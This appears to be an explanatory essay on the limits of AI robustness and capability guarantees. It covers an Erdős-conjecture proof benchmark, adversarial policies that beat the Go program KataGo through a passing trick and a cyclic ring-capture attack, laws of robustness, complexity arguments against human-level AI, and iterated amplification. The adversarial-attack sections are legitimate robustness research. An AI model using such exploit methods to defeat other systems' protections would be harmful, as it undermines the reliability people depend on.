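In September 2026, Epoch AI published a test that combines expensive attempts with a very reliable checker. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, and a separate program checks that the proof is valid and that the system hasn't changed the question.

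Each system got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), at costs of $218 and $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or different settings. Over all attempts, including the original run, it solved five of the 68 conjectures:

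| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Conjecture 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which every selection has a different total. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of members. GPT-6 Astra proved that it need not be.

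The original run included one of the two disproofs of conjecture 1, but it didn't count towards the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so the test used a cheaper model's prices and allowed more spending than intended. Adamczewski and Bloom later corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices.

Epoch estimates an average cost of about $10,000 per solution in the fixed-budget test. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 for each solved conjecture. Neither average predicts the cost of solving a particular conjecture. The system solved conjecture 74 every time, for at most $271, while most of the others remained unsolved however much Epoch spent.

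Epoch completed 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved conjectures, two to five on each, and all of them failed. If an average attempt at these had more than about a 1.7% chance of success, the chance of no successes would have been below 5%. The results are much weaker evidence about any single conjecture, since a success rate of 60% is unlikely but still possible after three failures. Repeated attempts have an exact guarantee when the success rate p is known, but for an open problem nobody knows p beforehand.

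The scores may also underestimate the system's mathematical ability, since a correct argument counts only if the system can write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model. The formal version of the proof took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the original could cite.

Other attempts soon solved more of the conjectures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. Many came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The list includes only successes, so it can't be used to estimate a success rate or the cost of a solution.

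## Go programs and adversarial inputs: better on average, still beatable

Go programs now play far better than any human in normal games, yet researchers have repeatedly trained weak opponents that beat them. A program that plays against an opponent can tolerate fewer failures than a system that looks for proofs, which can fail hundreds of times and still be useful because one success is enough. An opponent who finds one weakness in a program can use it in every game.

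KataGo is the strongest openly available Go program. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A search then follows promising moves ahead and applies the network to the positions they lead to. The number of *visits* per move measures how much searching KataGo does. KataGo learns by playing itself, training the network to predict the moves the search ranked highest and the winner of each game.

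After 513 GPU-days of training, KataGo could beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players. By 2022 its networks had trained for about 30 times as long. Before a match in July 2026, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, said it was "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game, according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He won the match with a two-stone head start in every game. In The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he added that he still couldn't say he would beat KataGo consistently with that advantage.

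### An opponent that loses to amateurs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent, or *adversary*, only to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training began against an early version of KataGo because an untrained adversary would have lost every game against the full program. As the adversary improved, the researchers switched to stronger versions and then gave KataGo more search.

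The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing, which let the adversary end the game while ahead on points. It needed only 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped it completely.

The researchers then trained a second adversary against the protected program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned this *cyclic attack* from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

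More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the improvement was slow. With 4,096 visits per move, enough to play much better than any human, it lost 97.3% of games to the adversary. With 10 million visits, about 2,400 times as many, it still lost 72%. At that setting, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which was a principled reason to expect Go programs to do better. But real training covers only a tiny fraction of the game's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

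### Three attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from cyclic positions. This is a mild form of *adversarial training*, in which a model trains on inputs chosen to make it fail. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new network using only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

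In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this programme and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

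These are the adversaries' win rates against some of the networks. The 27% comes from the research organisation FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Go program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| | 1 million | 82% |
| | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
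| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 network wasn't necessarily weaker than the earlier ones, because each network faced a different adversary. A win rate measures only the best attack found so far, and a better one may exist. Each rate at 100,000 visits or more comes from just 40 or 50 games.

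Adversarial training did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. One new adversary, trained against the nine-round program with less than 5% of that program's training compute, won 81% of games at 512 visits. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and further training didn't help. The 42% in the table came from a different adversary, which used 26% of the program's compute. Wang and colleagues thought that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might require an impractical amount of compute.

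Each defence worked mainly against attacks that had already been used in its training. In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer explained that cyclic groups come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on the size of the ring, what lies inside it and how the surrounding groups are placed. They are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to them. An adversary needs to find only one variety that the network misjudges.

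Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. KataGo sometimes gave away two stones because it overlooked a rule against repeating earlier positions. An adversary that exploited this won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. More search fixed this weakness more easily than it fixed the cyclic one.

The transformer also lost, so convolution can't be the only cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two designs, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. They suspect self-play training, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

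Depth does matter to some extent. The KataGo project cautions on its *Extra Networks* page that a tiny network from April 2025 has too few layers to take in the whole board at once, so it may be unusually weak when very large groups are at stake, "more than neural nets in Go already are". KataGo's training site lists two strong new networks from March and April 2026, but the published tests by Tseng and colleagues stop at May 2024, so they don't show whether the newer networks are harder to exploit.

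### Does robustness need a larger network?

Image classifiers have a similar weakness. Changing an image too slightly for a person to notice can often make the classifier give a different answer. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*.

In a 2018 online discussion, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, offered what he considered the most reasonable guess about the cause. He thought that a network has to be larger to classify every slightly altered image correctly than to get most of them right, and that a larger network also needs more data. He expected adversarial training to produce a robust classifier if the network was large enough and had enough data.

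Bubeck and Sellke proved a version of the first part in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). Suppose a network has to fit n examples with d inputs each, and the labels contain some noise. About n parameters are usually enough, but if the output must also change smoothly with the input, the network needs about n × d.

They measure smoothness by the *Lipschitz constant* L, which is the fastest rate at which the output changes as the input moves. If a function with p parameters fits the data more closely than the noise allows the true pattern to, then, ignoring constants and logarithms,

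L ≥ √(nd/p).

The proof resembles the one for the Occam bound. In high dimensions, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so it can't be close to +1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. If each label is randomly +1 or −1 with equal probability, the chance that a given function of this kind fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of e^p functions, so the chance that any of them fits is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

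MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Counting every pixel as a dimension, the formula gives:

- with 60,000 parameters, L is at least about 28
- with 240,000 parameters, L is at least about 14
- with 47 million parameters, L can be as low as about 1

A function with n(d + 1) parameters can achieve a low L by storing every training image and its label. Its output fades smoothly to zero as the input moves away from each stored image. This takes about 47 million numbers, so the theorem's requirement can't be much lower. The function only memorises the data, so smoothness doesn't guarantee good prediction.

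Pixels in real images depend heavily on one another, so an MNIST image has far fewer effective dimensions than its 784 pixels. Bubeck and Sellke assume between 15 and 150, and estimate that a robust network for MNIST needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, accuracy on adversarially altered digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The estimate is therefore too high for the jump but of the right order of magnitude for the best results. For ImageNet they estimate 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They call all of this highly speculative.

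The theorem assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size and inputs from a distribution such as a bell curve. Its conclusion doesn't apply if a developer stops training before the network fits the noise. Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) considers other input distributions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers data in which each example depends on the one before. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open.

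L is the function's slope at its steepest point, which may be far from any real image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data and have an extremely small slope on average while still being steep somewhere. A test on typical inputs could easily miss the steep places.

### A robust classifier that training can't find

The theorem says how large a robust network must be, but not whether an optimiser can find one. Bubeck, with different colleagues, had already shown that it sometimes can't. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why classifiers are vulnerable:

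- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too many examples.
- Finding one takes too much computation.
- Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They give evidence that a shortage of examples is not what prevents robust learning. If a robust classifier exists among a finite set of candidates, the number of examples needed to find it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, as in the Occam bound. But their method compares all the candidates, which may take exponential time.

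They then construct a task that is hard because of the computation it requires. The inputs look like a bell curve in d dimensions, except in a few hidden directions where the two classes are far apart. The distributions in those directions match many of the bell curve's averages, so simple statistics don't reveal the directions. A moderate number of examples contain enough information to find them, and a classifier that knew them could tolerate large changes to its inputs. An efficient learner can separate the classes with a flat boundary, but small changes can push inputs across it.

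Any statistical query learner needs a number of queries exponential in d to find a classifier that tolerates even small changes to its input. This holds even if the replies are exponentially precise, and however large the learner's network is. The bound also covers adversarial training by noisy gradient descent, because that method still averages over examples after altering them.

Christiano's conjecture therefore can't be true of every task, at least for learners of this kind. But he was guessing about natural images, and Bubeck and colleagues designed their task to be hard. They believe it is hard for all efficient algorithms but couldn't prove it.

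A larger network can also fail because robustness may require too much computation. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) proves that for some tasks an efficient classifier can be accurate on ordinary inputs, but only an inefficient one can be robust. On those tasks, no network of polynomial size would be robust, however the developer trained it.

### Robustness improves with scale, but slowly

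Among real image classifiers, larger models are usually more robust. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fitted a straight line to average failure rates across six kinds of altered or unusual images, and found that each tenfold increase in parameters lowered the rate by about 13 percentage points. The line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, so the trend can't continue past that point. The tests used random changes, masks and corrupted images instead of searching for the worst change to each image, so they measure average performance on harder inputs, not worst-case performance.

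*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) studied adversarial training with 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. Its scaling laws accurately predicted robustness for model and dataset sizes that weren't used in the fit. The paper also showed how to match the previous best result with 20% less compute. But it concluded that further progress needs more efficient algorithms and better architectures "rather than simply scaling".

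Some networks come with a proof that small changes to the input can't alter their answers. For example, a network can be designed so that no class's score changes by more than the input does. If the winning score then leads by 0.2, no input change smaller than 0.1 can alter the answer. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that for networks of this type, extra training on a fixed dataset brought diminishing gains. More data helped, but those gains also faded eventually if the network didn't grow. This fits Christiano's view that capacity and data have to increase together.

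The evidence for language models is less settled. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) says earlier studies did not resolve whether scale helps or hurts robustness. It argues that comparing model sizes means little without also considering how much compute attackers and defenders use, because changing either could drastically alter the result.

### What an average can promise

Average performance does limit how badly a system can do on somewhat different inputs. If no input becomes more than r times as common as it was in testing, then

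new error rate ≤ r × old error rate.

Suppose a Go program plays 10,000 independent test games without making a certain kind of blunder. We can then be 95% confident that it makes the blunder in fewer than 0.03% of such games. If the situations that cause it become 100 times as common, this upper limit rises to 3%, and at 3,500 times it passes 100%, so the program could blunder in every game. An adversary that can steer each game towards these situations can easily make them that much more common, so the test puts no limit on how often the program will blunder against it.

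An average error rate rules out mistakes altogether only if it is smaller than the probability of the rarest input. Go has 10¹⁷² possible positions, so the rarest has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁷², and no test could measure an error rate that low. Turning good average performance into a worst-case assurance therefore requires something more, such as a search for failures during training or a proof about the trained network.

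The proofs for image classifiers cover only small changes to particular images. Go has no obvious equivalent of a small change, so Tseng and colleagues used other standards. A robust program shouldn't make losing blunders that a human would avoid, and training an adversary to beat it should take a lot of compute. More speculatively, they wanted extra search to overcome any remaining weaknesses efficiently. None of the defended programs was as robust as a human.

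Developers can more easily promise resistance to a known attack, since Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed adversary takes little computation. They might also hope to promise that failures exist but would take too much computation to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) formally defines this kind of protection, in which the limits on efficient computation would help the defender instead of the attacker. Nobody has such a guarantee for KataGo. A successful attack puts an upper bound on the computation needed to find a weakness, but a failed attack doesn't show that the next one will need more.

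## Claims that complexity theory puts human-level AI out of reach

Some researchers go further and conclude from computational lower bounds that no computer can learn to behave like a person in a feasible amount of time. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit attempt to prove this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist in principle. But they claim that machine learning can't find one without an astronomical amount of time and data.

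### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples of human behaviour as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, described in n bits, with something a person might do in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

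probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The first term on the right is the chance level. If people might do 5 of 100 possible things, a random choice looks human 5% of the time. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², an accuracy of 5.01% would be enough. Ingenia's method can also fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

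Ingenia, a hypothetical engineer, has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She also knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers have a harder task, so any lower bound on the difficulty of her task must also apply to theirs.

The proof uses another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. Someone supplies random n-bit strings, each with a one-bit label, and promises that one of two things is true:

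- some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly
- no program of at most k bits predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin flip

The task is to tell which. Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard. An efficient method for Ingenia's problem would solve it as follows:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K = k, and let the method learn from the examples.
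2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat this many times, because the method may succeed only occasionally, and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

If a perfect program exists, the method will almost certainly find a program that beats chance in one of the runs, and if no program beats chance, it will find none. The procedure would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which nearly everyone believes is impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the *Ingenia theorem*.

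"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" concludes that any AI system built in the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind. It describes existing systems as at best "decoys" that make errors in exponentially many situations. The paper applies the same conclusion to separate abilities such as language and reasoning. It argues that building these abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because an efficient way of combining them would solve the intractable problem.

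### An arbitrary distribution

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), Guerzhoy (2024) objects that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two different senses. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on the artificial examples in step 1, so it needn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

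The proof works only if the method can learn from every such distribution. It shows that for every efficient learner, there is some distribution on which that learner fails, but van Rooij and colleagues need to show that every efficient learner fails on the distribution of human behaviour.

Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour with the labelled images in ImageNet. The proof still works, even though neural networks have learned to classify those images. It would even imply that a computer can't learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

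He compares the mistake to one about logic puzzles. It is NP-hard to decide whether an arbitrary set of logical conditions can all be true at once. But if each condition involves only two variables, a computer can decide quickly, so the general result doesn't show that a particular puzzle is hard.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players follow the rules, for example, and the scenes people see have the regular structure of natural images. The requirement that a computer can draw the examples quickly doesn't exclude distributions without such structure. A lower bound proved under Ingenia's ideal conditions therefore doesn't necessarily apply to real engineers. Her data are cleaner than theirs, but the proof also requires her method to handle distributions they may never meet.

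A corrected proof would also have to account for a learner's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The *No Free Lunch* theorems imply that no learner is better than another across all possible problems. But on any particular problem, some learners do much better than others, as convolutional networks do on images. A proof about human behaviour would therefore have to show that no efficient learner has a bias suited to it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related objection when François Chollet cited No Free Lunch against the idea of an intelligence explosion, arguing that the theorem shows only that nothing beats brute-force search on random instances, which is little help in finding the limits of AI.

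### Can the proof be repaired?

One might argue that human behaviour includes arbitrary computations, since a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. Guerzhoy replies that if the training data include the intermediate steps people write down, the learning problem may become much easier, as it did for sparse parity. If the data leave out these steps, the problem may no longer be interesting. For instance, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key, so a machine could behave like a person without this ability, by choosing a key of its own.

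The proof also has a smaller gap. The second case of Perfect-vs-Chance, as van Rooij and colleagues state it, concerns only programs of at most k bits. A learner that is allowed to return a longer program could beat chance in both cases, so the proof doesn't cover it. This gap is easier to close because the argument from pseudorandom functions applies to networks of any polynomial size.

Even a theorem about human behaviour would not show that human-level AI is out of reach if it described only how the required computation grows with problem size. When n = 1,000, an exponential method that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only 1,024, while a polynomial method that takes n¹⁰ steps needs 10³⁰. One would also have to estimate the computation required for situations as complex as those people face.

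Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct answer to Guerzhoy. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and cite the theorem in support. Radboud University quotes van Rooij as warning researchers not to rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". Much of that warning could be right even if the theorem shows nothing about human behaviour, because a system can imitate people's answers without producing them the way people do.

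The theorem does establish that no efficient method learns from every source of examples, assuming that NP-hard problems have no efficient solution. It doesn't establish whether human behaviour is easy or hard to learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

### If intelligence is hard to find, how did evolution find it?

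In an earlier forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Kosoy treated building AGI as a search for a program that scores high on a measure of intelligence, and conjectured that the search time grows exponentially with the program's length. If each extra bit doubled the time, even a 200-bit program would take about 10⁶⁰ times as long to find as a very short one.

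The conjecture rests on analogies, and Kosoy described the reasoning as handwaving. Mathematics seems to rule out methods that are too good to be true, such as a single procedure that proves every provable theorem and always finishes. AGI would be a "magic wand" of this kind, because people could give it any other problem. Solomonoff induction also becomes exponentially slow when it is made computable by limiting each program's running time.

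A difficulty for these claims is that evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources. Kosoy suggested that this was luck. In an infinite universe, even an extremely unlikely event happens somewhere, and if intelligence depends on such an event, observers will exist only where it happened. On this account, the brain has an "easy" part that natural selection could improve gradually and a "hard" part that appeared by chance, probably in a chimpanzee-like ancestor. Engineers couldn't expect the same luck, so they would have to copy the hard part from the brain.

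Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses the same difficulty against sceptics. Suppose that human language comes from a purely physical process, and that producing creatures capable of it is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy would rather doubt that P ≠ NP. But there is another possibility, because evolution needed to find only one kind of mind, and that could have been an easy case of a problem that is intractable in general. Guerzhoy himself argued against van Rooij and colleagues that intractable problems can have easy cases.

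Readers of Kosoy's post raised other objections. One pointed out that an exponential problem can still be manageable at the size that matters, and Kosoy agreed that human-level AI might be feasible for this reason. Another observed that we only need to find an intelligent program, not the shortest one.

The conjecture also concerns building intelligence from scratch, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote. Achille and Soatto showed that data can greatly shorten a search if they share enough information with the solution. Training on human text may therefore be a way of copying from brains that is much easier than the reverse engineering Kosoy expected.

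### Ways round worst-case hardness

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern reconstructs a more general argument against powerful AI and rejects every step of it. In this argument, most important tasks are NP-hard or worse, so the best possible agent could solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and would gain only slightly larger rewards, with little effect in the long run.

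The essay disputes the first step by listing seven ways to avoid worst-case hardness. Approximation is one of the most useful. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but by 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Typical instances also tend to be easier than the worst ones, and programs have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities.

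Sometimes people can change the problem instead of solving it. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow barcodes on the floor. The remaining ways around a complexity limit are to exploit an unproved assumption that turns out to be false, use algorithms that make random choices, specialise in one kind of input, or work on problems that people wouldn't attempt.

Gwern adds that complexity classes don't depend on constant factors such as hardware speed. The benefit of faster hardware depends on the problem. A machine a million times faster can handle inputs 100 times as large if the work grows as n³, but only slightly larger inputs if the work doubles with each extra unit of input, as with the 128-bit key.

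In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson points out that P ≠ NP would plausibly limit brains as well as computers. To outperform people, machines would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us. A lower bound that applies equally to brains and computers can't show that machines will fall short of people.

Ramez Naam, one of the writers Gwern criticized, argued that AI systems couldn't improve themselves explosively. Suppose that building an AI of ability N takes N² units of work, and that a team of ability 1 can build an AI of ability 2. With the same time and hardware, that AI can build one of ability 2.83, which can build one of 3.36, with later generations approaching a limit of 4. But if the hardware also doubles with each generation, ability doubles too. Naam acknowledged that his model left out hardware improvements. Even if the limit were real, it would restrict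 growth beyond human level without preventing machines from reaching that level.

### Protein structure as a test case

Naam also mentioned protein folding as a problem that can be exponentially hard. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In a simplified version called the *HP model*, each amino acid either repels water (H) or doesn't (P), and the chain lies on a grid without crossing itself. The best fold has the most pairs of H's that are adjacent on the grid but not along the chain. For example, the chain HPPH has no such pairs when straight, but bending it into a square creates one.

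A chain of 100 amino acids has more than 10⁴⁰ possible shapes on a flat grid. In 1998 Berger and Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid, and Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, nevertheless predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well. In a 2020 blind test on proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. A score of about 90 is comparable to a laboratory measurement.

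AlphaFold 2 learned from well over 100,000 measured structures, and it compares each new chain with related chains from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together across these chains, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 doesn't search for the best fold of an arbitrary chain. Natural proteins are also likely to be easy cases, since a protein that took years to fold would be useless to a cell.

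AlphaFold 2's success refutes the inference that the shapes of useful proteins must be unpredictable because finding the best fold in a general model is NP-hard. The theorems still hold, and an efficient method for finding the best fold of every HP chain would prove that P = NP. AlphaFold 2 is less accurate for proteins with few known relatives, so its success doesn't extend to every chain a chemist could make.

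Extra computation wasn't enough on its own either, because the network depended on decades of laboratory measurements. Nobody could have guaranteed the result from theory. The blind test checked the network after training, and it supports confidence only in predictions for proteins similar to those tested.

### Problems that are hard on typical instances

Some problems stay hard even when an approximate answer is enough and the instance is typical. In a *chaotic* system, small differences grow exponentially from almost any starting point. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, an initial error of 0.001 degrees grows to about 1 degree in 10 days. Measuring the temperature a thousand times more precisely then allows only 10 more days of forecasting.

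The main obstacle to long-range prediction is missing information, which no amount of computation can replace. If we knew the starting state and the rules exactly, each extra day of simulation would need only a few more digits of precision. The missing information limits both AI and people, but this is not an example of computational hardness like the planted clique problem. Gwern's answer would be to change the problem, and the essay quotes a remark attributed to John von Neumann that we shall control the processes we can't predict.

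In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because people, and the processes that exhibit intelligence, are complex systems whose behaviour our models can't capture. They also argue that machines won't cope with open-ended environments that are *non-ergodic*, meaning roughly that past averages aren't a reliable guide to the future.

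Even if nobody can predict exactly what a particular person will do, a machine might still behave intelligently. People can't predict each other exactly either, and they manage in changing environments by observing what happens and adjusting. To establish that human-level AI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that machines can't observe and adjust well enough.

Cryptography gives a clearer example of problems that seem computationally hard on typical instances. In the Pebblebed essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that such problems also occur often enough in nature to limit any AI, however intelligent. This is plausible, but an AI may be able to achieve its goal without solving the hard problem. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency gets around encryption by stealing keys, tampering with hardware and exploiting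 software bugs.

A task can also stay difficult for a long time when no lower bound explains why. In a Hacker News discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity No Bar to AI*, one commenter agreed that many NP-hard problems are easy on average, but asked why robots still struggled to handle objects in untidy surroundings, something animals do routinely.

### Comparing the forecasts with current systems

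Current AI systems can count against forecasts based on a theorem about how computation grows, though they can't refute the theorem itself. Van Rooij and colleagues claim that systems produced in practice fail even the Ingenia theorem's low standard of doing slightly better than chance. But predicting the next token in human-written text is a way of predicting human behaviour, and in the earlier example with 32,000 tokens, a language model with a loss of 2 typically gives the correct token over 4,000 times the probability that a uniform guess would.

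Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language as well, though text is only part of what people do. They allow that trivially simple situations may be learnable, but ordinary text is not trivially simple. Their broader forecast about the next few decades is harder to test, because they say anyone who finds an AI very human-like isn't testing it critically enough. Critical tests often reveal differences, but the forecast can fail only if someone decides in advance which results would count against it.

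Kosoy wrote that the hard step, if it exists, must lie beyond what AI software could do at the time. Kosoy identified two distinguishing abilities of human intelligence: finding patterns expressible in language or logic, and solving problems in many areas. Language models now do both to a considerable extent, which makes it less likely that these abilities require a lucky accident or a copy of the brain's machinery.

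Landgrebe and Smith argue that prominent benchmarks overstate progress because test questions leak into training data, some tests are badly constructed, and developers optimise for high scores. The objection about leaks applies much less to the five Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra settled, since no earlier solutions were known. Those results are still narrow evidence, because a conjecture stays the same while the system works on it, unlike the open-ended environments Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

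## Iterated amplification: a dispute over which guarantees training needs

An AI system in an open-ended environment will meet questions unlike those in its training data. Some guarantees from learning theory hold even if the data keep changing. In 2018 Paul Christiano hoped to use such guarantees in a plan for training powerful AI systems to do what people intend. Readers questioned him at length about whether the guarantees were strong enough.

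Christiano had finished a PhD in learning theory the year before and then researched AI alignment at OpenAI (Filan 2021). His plan, *iterated amplification*, starts with a person who answers questions with help from a weak AI model, A. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to many copies of A, and combines their answers. Christiano calls this team Amplify(A). The developer then trains a new model to give the team's answers by itself, and the new model becomes the assistant in the next round. KataGo's training is similar, with search in place of the team.

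Zhu (2018) wrote *Paul's research agenda FAQ* to clear up common misunderstandings of the plan. Christiano had no major disagreements with it, and the argument over guarantees took place in its comments.

### What a regret bound promises

Suppose a learner answers one question in each of T rounds, and each answer has a loss between 0 and 1. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule in a comparison class. If the best rule would have been wrong 5% of the time and the learner's regret averages 0.1 per round, the learner was wrong 15% of the time. A regret bound is a limit on regret that is guaranteed in advance.

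A simple case shows how such a bound can hold for any sequence of questions. Suppose the class contains 2⁴⁰ rules (about a trillion) for answering yes-or-no questions. One of them is always right, and the learner finds out the correct answer after each question. The learner can give the answer favored by most of the rules that haven't yet made a mistake. Whenever that answer is wrong, it discards at least half of the remaining rules. This can happen at most 40 times before only one rule is left, so the learner makes at most 40 mistakes, even if an opponent chooses the questions.

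The learner could make few mistakes and still need a lot of computation, because it might have to consult a trillion rules in every round. The 40 mistakes could also come at any time. Both points matter for Christiano's plan.

When Christiano said that a model could learn to do a task, he meant roughly that training would do about as well as the best rule in some class, where the class includes a rule that does the task well. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent with stochastic gradient descent achieving this in practice for neural networks. He didn't name a particular class, but it can't include every small circuit, because an efficient learner that competed with all of them would break pseudorandom functions.

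His argument then goes as follows:

1. If the amplification step works properly, Amplify(A) can succeed at a suitable task as long as A can do certain subtasks that are "not too hard".
2. For each such subtask, some model in the comparison class does well on average, and training brings A close to that model's performance.
3. With enough training, A therefore does the subtasks well on average, and so Amplify(A) succeeds at the original task on average.

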